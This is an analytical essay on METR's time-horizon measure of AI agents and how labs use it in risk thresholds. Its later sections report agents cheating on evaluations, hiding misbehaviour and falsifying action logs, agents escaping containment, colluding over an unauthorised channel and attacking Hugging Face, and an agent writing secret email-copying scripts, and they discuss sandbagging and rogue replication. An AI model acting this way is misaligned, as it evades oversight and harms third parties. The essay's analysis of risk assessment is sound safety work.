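On one of the nine benchmarks, a set of questions about videos, METR found no link between video length and success. A horizon has no clear meaning there, because METR's formula relies on success falling as tasks get longer, and β, the steepness of that fall, is close to zero. Suppose β is 0.01 and a typical video lasts ten minutes. A model that answers 49% of the questions would have a 50% horizon of eleven seconds, and one that answers 51% would have a horizon of nine hours. A gain of two percentage points, which could easily be luck, would move a model past an eight-hour threshold.

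Length can also fail as a guide within software. OpenAI built a benchmark called SWE-Lancer from real freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid. It found that price, which should be a decent stand-in for hours of work, did not correlate with a model's success. Nearly a year after SWE-Lancer appeared, one of METR's lead researchers wrote that he still did not know why. Price may be a poor measure of hours, since clients pay more for urgent jobs or for a freelancer they trust. Or length may matter little for these jobs, and only timing people on them would settle it.

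### OpenAI's own research tasks

Companies can also look at how agents perform on work their own staff give them. OpenAI published such figures in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, explains the basic method. An AI classifier reviews researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long they would probably take a person and leaves out sessions whose outcome is unclear.

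The first two rows of the table show OpenAI's estimates. The last two come from a rough calculation that places every task at the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale (2 hours 50 minutes or 5 hours 39 minutes) and draws METR's curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
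| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On this reading, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The odds of success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve (β fell from 1.0 to 0.66). The small change in the 80% horizon may be partly an artefact of the fit. METR warns that its two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on long tasks can pull down the 80% horizon. The 80% figure here also lies far below the shortest task in either band, so OpenAI's results for tasks of a few minutes would be better evidence.

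iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may also have changed which jobs they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid the jobs that agents get wrong. METR's suite does not have this problem, because every model attempts the same tasks.

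Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and, according to iXBT, 72% of technical questions. They succeeded at 35% of requests to launch training runs, 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. Success rates for broader categories ranged from 69% for communication to 43% for research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* dates these broader figures to August through October.

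Some of that spread may arise because requests to monitor a run are shorter than requests for code. If the requests were equally long, the monitoring horizon would be 11 times the serving-code horizon for β = 1, and about 39 times for β = 0.66. These differences are within one company's research department, among jobs that METR might well group together as software and research.

Agents also do not always succeed alone. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. METR's agents get no such help, so this difference makes OpenAI's agents look better relative to the benchmark.

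### Naam's thirtyfold gap

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) argues that charts based on METR's method badly overstate what agents can do in practice. It uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. At 80% success, it puts the horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes on Google's.

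He compares these with what the benchmark trend predicts. METR has no long record of 80% horizons for the newest models, so he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for models compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five additional ECI points. Extending that rule to the newest models gives horizons 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

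The 33-fold gap is too large to come from a small error in the rule. It amounts to about five doublings, or 25 ECI points. The index has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch's figures and 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version, so the gap equals at least a year and a half of progress.

Before making the comparison, Naam raised the success rates in OpenAI's data to allow for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools, because such failures don't show that an agent lacks ability. This lengthened the horizon and narrowed the gap, though he says his overall conclusions change little without the adjustment. The rough calculation above also gives 16 minutes, but from unadjusted data, so the exact figure depends on how one draws the curve.

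Part of the gap comes from whose working time is being estimated. If OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would need, and the 5-to-18-fold difference that METR found between maintainers and contractors holds there too, a task that takes a familiar engineer 16 minutes could take a newcomer one to five hours. That leaves a gap of 2 to 7 times. Naam says others had put this difference at up to tenfold, and argues that a 33-fold gap is too large for it to explain. His argument holds if the difference is at most tenfold, but does not clearly hold if it can reach 18-fold. How much of the gap this difference explains depends on whether OpenAI's time estimates are for an insider or a newcomer, which its September account of the method does not specify.

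The choice of success rate also matters. If the working-week tasks that Faisal reports for METR's new suite amount to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that is about 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data, a gap at the top of the contractor range. Much of the gap that remains at an 80% success rate comes from the flat curve on real work, where agents fail at some short jobs and succeed at some long ones. Naam's figure therefore matters more to a reader worried about reliable automation than to one worried about a harm that needs only an occasional success.

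Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts, so the gap is widening. This agrees with the nearly flat bottom row of the table, though the same doubts about the mix of tasks and the fitted curve apply. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, uses Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had predicted very short timelines from the METR and ECI trends.

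Agents have been useful despite low reliability, because someone who can easily check the results can discard the failures and keep the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. Two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times.

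For the same reason, short horizons on real work offer less reassurance about AI research itself. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Writing before Naam's article appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that AI might soon improve itself with little human help. If METR's estimate is right, agents can speed up research while their 80% horizon on real tasks is still measured in minutes. Naam cites the estimate alongside work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He also objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling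 evidence.

### Work without an answer key

OpenAI's September analysis covered only tasks for which its classifier could find a true outcome, and METR's original suite included only tasks that a program could score. Both methods leave out work whose quality is a matter of judgment. Timothy B. Lee writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that jobs in real workplaces connect to other jobs, that their goals shift as people work on them, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

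METR added some tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's account of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose judgment tasks that matter for automating AI research, so these failures are directly relevant to autonomy risk.

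Neither task fits easily on a scale of hours. Reading and scoring an argument presumably takes a person far less than a week, yet the models that fell short on it can finish programming work that would take a person a week. If no AI-designed evaluation is useful, the success rate is zero at whatever length METR tried, which gives an upper limit on the horizon but not an estimate of it.

The results cover only two kinds of task, and METR's own staff decided what counted as useful in one of them, so they do not prove that these models are incapable of judgment. Still, there is a plausible explanation for the lag. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. That works badly where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new line of research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often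 criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said the failures did not surprise him.

### How the task list decides the number

Even within METR's software suite, a few tasks can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* examines the original 59-minute horizon estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded at about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, so one would expect a longer horizon. But it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The suite had only six tasks in that range, most of them from hacking contests. The post suggests that the model may have done badly on them because AI companies treat hacking as a dangerous skill. If so, the horizon partly reflected a safety decision rather than the model's ability to sustain long work.

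The shortage of tasks in the decisive range seems to have had little effect on that model's estimate. Its horizon on suite 1.1 was one hour. GPT-5's estimate, however, rose by more than half in the same revision, so the effect of such a shortage can differ greatly between models.

METR describes two ways its task suite could favour some abilities over others. First, METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two, which could tilt the suite toward skills that are about to improve, even when the designers try to treat people and models fairly. Second, any task a program can score can also serve as a training exercise, and developers train heavily on such exercises. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than those exercises, which it concedes is hard.

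Correcting for the mix of tasks afterwards is no easier. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a forum post, uses METR's transcripts to investigate why agents are so much better at some tasks than at others. It found little support for any of the explanations it tested. The writer attributes this mostly to limits of the data and method, but also thinks that simple, measurable properties of tasks may not describe the difference. Without a way to identify the relevant types of task, a policy could hardly set a multiplier for each one.

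Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten human survival. He objects that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of its peers and that the tasks were artificial. He bases the second objection on METR's own paper, which reports that a program scores every task, none involves other agents, and few require economical use of a scarce resource or penalize a single mistake.

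These omissions matter especially for risk, because a real cyberattack has defenders who respond, tools that run out or stop working, and mistakes that expose the attacker. An agent's horizon on solitary tasks with recoverable mistakes could greatly overstate how long an operation it could sustain. Witkin's complaint about the sample is less damaging. METR accepts that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired, and says that different conventions for human times could shift horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Even the 2.3-fold shift in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is small compared with the drop on visual computer work.

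In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call the project's premise flawed because it treats human time as a measure of difficulty. The evidence from METR's suite is mostly against them, since the difficulty curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted rises over most of its range. The video questions and the SWE-Lancer prices are better evidence for their objection, since neither length nor price, its stand-in, predicted anything there.

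A year later, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded the range of METR's chart only at a 50% success rate, and that the existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He also noted that the chart covers only software and does not show how models improved. He thinks much of the recent gain came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters, rather than from larger models.

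METR largely agrees about reliability, but measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each band of length, more than the whole of suite 1.1, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could not score 99%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. There is some evidence against Marcus on the role of tools. A commenter in the forum debate *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR compared Codex and Claude Code, the companies' own coding tools, with its standard set-up and found no significant difference. However, METR was comparing different sets of tools, and did not test what a model could do without any.

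### What the hours refer to

A threshold in hours refers to performance on a particular set of tasks, so a model that meets an eight-hour threshold can't necessarily do a day's work of another kind. The table shows what an eight-hour horizon on METR's suite would correspond to on other kinds of work if the ratios above held. Those ratios come from different models and years, so the figures are rough.

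| Work | Equivalent of eight hours on METR's suite |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 8 h |
| Repairs, in hours of the code's own maintainers | 27 min to 1 h 36 min |
| Visual computer use | 5 to 12 min |
| OpenAI's research tasks, at 80% success | about 15 min |
| Google's internal tasks, at 80% success | about 12 min |

A policy that sets its threshold in hours therefore has to specify whose times it uses, the task list and its version, and the success rate, and it needs a rule for when the list changes. Rescaling the threshold by a fixed factor would not work, because the move to suite 1.1 lengthened some models' horizons and shortened others. A developer could instead apply safeguards to any model that does at least as well as a named earlier model on the same tasks, and evaluators could rerun the earlier model whenever the list changes. This threshold would be less intuitive than one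 in hours, but it would not depend on how METR converts results into hours.

A company could also measure time horizons on tasks closer to the harm it fears. If it worries that AI will speed up AI development, its own research tasks would be a natural choice. But the company controls which tasks its researchers give to agents, and if they assign harder ones as models improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Outsiders also could not rerun the test. A company worried about cyberattacks would choose hacking tasks, which would produce a domain-specific threshold measured in hours.

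If a developer keeps the general list of software tasks, its threshold could trigger too early or too late, depending on the danger. For work like OpenAI's research tasks, where the gap is 33-fold, a software threshold would trigger about five doublings early, or 18 months at METR's latest rate of growth. For an ability that is ahead of a model's software work, as monitoring and answering technical questions were at OpenAI, the threshold could trigger late.

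## METR's risk assessments of OpenAI models

METR used time horizons most directly as evidence about danger when it assessed three OpenAI models: GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It argued that GPT-5 and Codex-Max could not yet do the long, difficult work that causing a catastrophe would require. If so, the models' inclinations and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards matter much less. Two weeks after METR published its report on Sol, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

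### Three assessments

METR is ultimately concerned about an AI takeover, and it assesses two developments that would make one more plausible. The first is AI research automation, in which AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off very rapid self-improvement. The second is rogue replication, in which an AI acquires the resources it needs to run without humans and keeps them despite attempts to shut it down. For GPT-5, METR also considered possible sabotage by a model inside the lab that built it.

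Both developments could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR tries to estimate an upper limit on how capable the company's next model might be. For GPT-5, it allowed for a further gain as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's earlier model, to GPT-5. On suite 1.0, o3's horizon was 110 minutes and GPT-5's was 137, a gain of about a quarter. Another gain of that size would give the next model a horizon of about 2 hours 51 minutes. Codex-Max's was just below that, at 2 hours 42 minutes. But an allowance defined by the size of the gain doesn't show how soon the company will exceed it, and METR concluded in its Codex-Max report that such allowances should be set in calendar time or compute to avoid circularity.

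For Codex-Max, METR therefore allowed for six months of progress. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible horizons for the model and a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. It then treated Codex-Max as 60 days older than it was, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. At the 97.5th percentile, the horizon reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Over seven months (five to April, plus the 60 days), growth alone would raise a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes to only about 5 hours 24 minutes if horizons double every seven months, or about nine hours if they double every four. METR thought most other extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its cap.

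| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats in the verdict | Research automation, rogue replication, sabotage | Research automation, rogue replication | Fully automated AI research |
| 50% horizon (95% interval) | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | 11.3 h (5 h to 40 h), which METR does not consider robust |
| Allowance for progress | A gain as large as from o3 to GPT-5 | Six months, capped at 20 h | None stated |
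| Verdict | Further incremental development unlikely to pose these risks | Very low takeover risk for six months if trends hold | Would not enable fully automated AI research |

METR assessed OpenAI's models under non-disclosure agreements that gave OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff the right to approve its reports. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat these assessments as formal oversight.

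### The argument from inability

METR does not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the November report relies on five premises:

1. Research automation and rogue replication each require an AI that can do work that would take a skilled person at least H hours.
2. The measured horizon is not far below what the model can really do.
3. No model that the company builds before the next assessment will have a horizon above the projected limit.
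4. The projected limit is below H.
5. There is no other route to comparable harm.

If all five are true, models built in that period pose little risk of catastrophe. METR worked mostly on measuring and forecasting the horizon. It had much less evidence about the value of H, although the argument fails if H is even modestly too high.

### How many hours a catastrophe would take

METR gave only a lower limit for H, writing that a 20-hour horizon was still below what it considered necessary for either threat. If that is correct, it is enough to support the verdict on Codex-Max, but a company setting a capability threshold also needs to know at what horizon the danger begins.

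METR illustrated a 20-hour horizon by listing tasks at which agents would still fail more than half the time, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing it, or setting up a language-model serving system that tolerates hardware faults. It argued that a tenfold acceleration of research would need close to full automation of engineering. Reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand, at least in some areas, so review alone could keep the speed-up below ten.

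The tenfold figure allows a rough calculation of H. Suppose checking an agent's work takes no time and a researcher must redo every failed task from scratch. The researcher's workload then falls to a tenth only if the agent succeeds 90% of the time, or at odds of nine to one. On METR's curve, this requires a 50% horizon 9^(1/β) times the length of a typical task, which is 9 times for β = 1 and 17 times for β = 0.77.

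If research divides neatly into one-hour tasks, H is therefore between 9 and 17 hours, below METR's cap of 20. If it divides into eight-hour tasks, H is between 72 and 139 hours. Both ranges would be 5 to 18 times higher if the task lengths are the times a company's own researchers take and METR's finding about maintainers and contractors applies to them. Depending on these assumptions, H could be anywhere from nine hours to well over two thousand.

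METR is probably right that the true figure is above 20, since research involves unfamiliar problems and checking takes time. But that is a judgment about how research work divides up, and measuring a model's horizon cannot confirm it. The nearest real-world evidence is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which concerns the pace of AI progress rather than the speed of individual researchers.

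METR gave no calculation for rogue replication. It argued that an AI hiding from police and fraud investigators would need to carry out much more complex operations, far more reliably, than its benchmark tasks require. A simple model shows how much the required horizon depends on whether the AI can retry failed jobs. Suppose the AI must complete 20 separate one-hour jobs and any failure ends the attempt. A 50% chance of overall success then requires about 97% reliability on each job, which for β = 1 means a 50% horizon of 28 hours. If the AI can try each job twice, and the two tries are independent, the required horizon drops to 4.4 hours. Real attempts would fall somewhere in between. Agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, and an investigator who freezes a bank account may prevent a retry, but an AI with many copies of itself could lose most of them and still succeed.

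No comparable estimate is possible for sabotage. A programmer might need ten minutes to make a damaging change to a company's code, and the hard part is escaping notice. METR left laboratory sabotage out of the Codex-Max assessment because it had struggled to decide which kinds to cover and thought a convincing assessment might require much closer work with the developer. It relied instead on OpenAI's assurances that the company did not use the model for critical safety work and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. These assurances concern access and supervision, and would matter just as much whatever the model's time horizon.

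### Hidden ability

A measured horizon can be too short if evaluators use the wrong tools or prompts, if some tasks are faulty, or if the model holds back on purpose. METR checked for all of these in November. It gave Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, METR's largest budget so far, but going beyond five million helped only modestly. The model did worse in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, than in METR's standard set-up, with an estimated horizon of under an hour. OpenAI also told METR that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this independently.

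Faulty tasks and cheating made more difference. Leaving out seven tasks that METR judged problematic raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating runs as successes raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Making both changes gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from two hours to more than seventeen. METR said that this "still seems far from concerning". But if the projection rises in proportion, its upper limit goes from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 26 hours, which is above the 20-hour cap. METR points out that leaving out the faulty tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by the same percentage, so Codex-Max's proportional lead over its predecessor did not change. Leaving out those tasks therefore doesn't affect whether progress appears to be on trend, but it does bring the horizon closer to any threshold set as a fixed number of hours.

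METR had weaker evidence about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found no sign of this in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning. In earlier tests, its automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. METR acknowledged that models like this one can probably tell when METR is testing them, and that it was less confident about sandbagging than it would like.

However, METR treats a benchmark horizon as a rough upper limit on what an agent can do in practice, because agents that solved hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed every automated test on real software jobs but very rarely passed a human review. This evidence supports METR's verdict for an agent working alone on an assigned job, but it is much less informative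 about agents that choose their own projects.

### From Codex-Max to Sol

METR's forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and its upper limit for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours in February, and its Mythos Preview had one of at least sixteen hours in May. Those measurements used the newer suite, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that METR's worst case for OpenAI was close to Anthropic's actual pace. In March, Cotra abandoned a forecast with a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026.

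METR could not say whether the forecast had held for OpenAI itself. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent set-up. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it accepted them. Only the lowest figure was within the projection, and METR (2026) did not consider any of the three robust.

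METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Unlike the argument about Codex-Max, this one does not use H, and it reassures only readers who already believe that the best existing models are safe.

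METR would have had trouble applying the earlier argument anyway, because its older suite might not have shown when a model reached the 20-hour cap. To estimate the longest horizon the suite could measure, METR had scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

Agents were improving much faster on other tests. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could complete tasks in the MirrorCode benchmark that would take people weeks. These tasks involve recreating a complex program without seeing its source code, which is similar to the Flash game on METR's list of jobs that agents would probably still fail. Success on them may not carry over to open-ended research, because an agent rebuilding a program can compare its version with the original at every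 step. But it does show that agents can far exceed a 20-hour limit on one kind of task while the limit holds for software tasks in general.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models including Sol, in a cybersecurity evaluation. Each was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that received impossible tasks by mistake began looking for ways to cheat, and some of them discovered one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed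 suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to do much of the reading. They did not investigate earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so their report covers the attack more fully than its causes and consequences.

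The attack does not strictly contradict METR's earlier verdicts, which concerned tenfold research acceleration and rogue replication. The July agents' activity wound down after many of their runs ended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the agents came closer to rogue replication than this suggests. He told a conference in November that they had taken control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, which is at least the first stage of rogue replication. On either view, the attack is evidence against the premise that there is no other route to serious harm. Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence.

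A short horizon would have been informative here, because agents with GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes could hardly have kept up a coordinated attack for two and a half days, no matter how many OpenAI had launched. But by July 2026 the best models had horizons of many hours, and whether an attack would happen depended little on the difference between eleven hours and twenty and more on three other factors.

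One was containment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. METR did not check that claim. If it is right, models with the same horizons would have been considerably less dangerous in ordinary use than in the test.

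Another was the number of agents. METR measures the horizon of one agent working alone, but the investigators found that the group reached milestones that no member could have reached by itself. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods. An evaluator could give METR's long tasks to a team of agents and measure the team's horizon, but the result would still depend on the team's size and means of communication. The agents that used the channel were also a small minority, no more than 6% if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents. A horizon measured at a 50% success rate describes typical performance, so it can miss the few unusual runs that could start an attack.

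The models' behavioral tendencies mattered most. OpenAI says the main driver was an internal research model that was comparable in scale to Sol and that its staff described as highly persistent. Similar scale suggests similar ability, so persistence may be the more important difference, and time horizons do not measure it. METR's only formal allowance for unreleased models had been the 60 days in the Codex-Max forecast, which accounts for somewhat greater capability but not for different behavior.

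METR had noticed signs of such behaviour in June. Its report on Sol mentions cheating, attempts to conceal misbehaviour and, among incidents OpenAI had shared, one in which a model told another to hide evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company able to catch such obvious misconduct would probably catch something worse. But it warned that later models might learn to evade monitoring, and that tests before release could not settle the question.

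The July incident weakens the comforting part of that reasoning, because obvious misconduct is reassuring only if somebody sees it and responds in time. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the attack to May and called it a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of models escaping their test environments and failed to act on others.

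A model's tendencies can also make the measurement unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. METR uses transcripts to decide which runs involved cheating, and for Sol that decision changed the horizon from 11.3 hours to more than 270.

METR now asks for different evidence, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers and outside experts examine three things: whether a company's internal incidents point to worse misalignment, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Time horizons bear mainly on research speed, and partly on whether agents could escape detection. For incidents, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*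 lists questions METR wants investigators to ask that time horizons don't answer, including which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether a particular training run had rewarded the behaviour.

### Task difficulty and time unattended

The July agents ran for days without anyone noticing what they were doing. This is weak evidence about their task horizons, because how long an agent runs unattended depends on the people running it. A company can leave a weak agent running all week or check a strong one every ten minutes.

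Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of starting something harmful in any unsupervised hour. An agent that works unsupervised for eight hours a day would do so about once every 1,250 days. If 1,200 agents ran unsupervised for three days, a total of 86,400 agent-hours, there would be about nine such events on average. The agents' horizon is the same in both cases, but it affects how far each event could go, because an agent with a longer horizon is more likely to finish what it starts.

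Some harmful acts take little skill or time. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI guessed that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. A competent programmer could probably write such a script in less than an hour, so even a model with a short horizon could do this kind of damage if it had access to an email system.

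A company can limit the number of agents it runs, the systems they can reach and the hours they work between human checks, even though it cannot shorten a model's horizon after training. It could tighten those limits as horizons lengthen, for example by halving the time agents may work unattended whenever the horizon doubles. It would also need to measure separately how often agents misbehave, because a model like the one that drove the July attack needs tight limits at any horizon.

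## Anthropic's autonomy thresholds

OpenAI was free to ignore METR's assessments, but in 2024 Anthropic had written a threshold measured in working hours into its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and attached duties to it. Its models outgrew the tests for that threshold in about a year, and the company now relies on how fast its models improve instead.

### A checkpoint in hours

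Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, set a threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) that a model could cross either by becoming able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Both are hard to test directly, so Anthropic added an earlier "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. Version 2.1, from March 2025, made the two conditions separate thresholds and kept the checkpoint as an earlier marker for both.

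Like METR, Anthropic was arguing from inability. A model that can't finish a day's programming can't replace a researcher whose projects last weeks, so Anthropic could treat any model below the checkpoint as below both thresholds. Anthropic committed to have its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard in place or nearly so by the time a model reached the checkpoint, to publish an update on its progress, and to start testing for the thresholds themselves. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to keep most outside attackers from stealing a model. The checkpoint was therefore a kind of screening trigger, and reaching it would not automatically bring in new safeguards. In the end, Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 standard because of its biological thresholds, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

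The phrase "a wide range" left Anthropic a lot of room to decide where the threshold was crossed. On METR's curve with a β of 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. An agent with an eight-hour horizon completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks. Anthropic could reasonably have put the crossing point at either horizon, although they are two doublings apart, or 14 months at METR's original rate of growth.

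Anthropic used its own tests, not METR's horizon, to decide whether its models had reached its autonomy thresholds. In one test, the model needed an average success rate of 50% on the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. In others, it had to find duplicate records in a dataset or make machine-learning code run faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4 both fell short on SWE-bench. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic also judged Opus 4 to be below the autonomy threshold at ASL-4, the company's next safety level. Anthropic relied on internal evidence for that judgment.

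### When the tests ran out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and wrote in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that all its AI R&D tests were close to saturation. The forum thread *wunan's Shortform* quotes Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, who thought the card contained very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was in the middle of the checkpoint's range, but its confidence interval was wider than the range.

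With its tests nearly saturated, Anthropic relied on a staff survey. Power users of Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated and that the model's time horizon was still limited.

The survey became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic's policy was completely rewritten as version 3.0 and no longer depended on task length. In a risk report that month, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate because the survey had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before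 it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the argument relied substantially on non-public material, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model. By then Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about twelve hours, past the top of the old checkpoint, so the checkpoint could no longer help distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

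### What counts as a doubling

Version 2.0 had already defined a dramatic acceleration in terms of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that the leading model's effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. An acceleration would be dramatic if two years of growth at that rate, roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35), happened in one year.

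*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes later wording, from the policy in force in November 2026, that drops the compute figure and refers to the models' capabilities. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of progress. Doubling means that a single year brings gains that would have taken two at the baseline rate.

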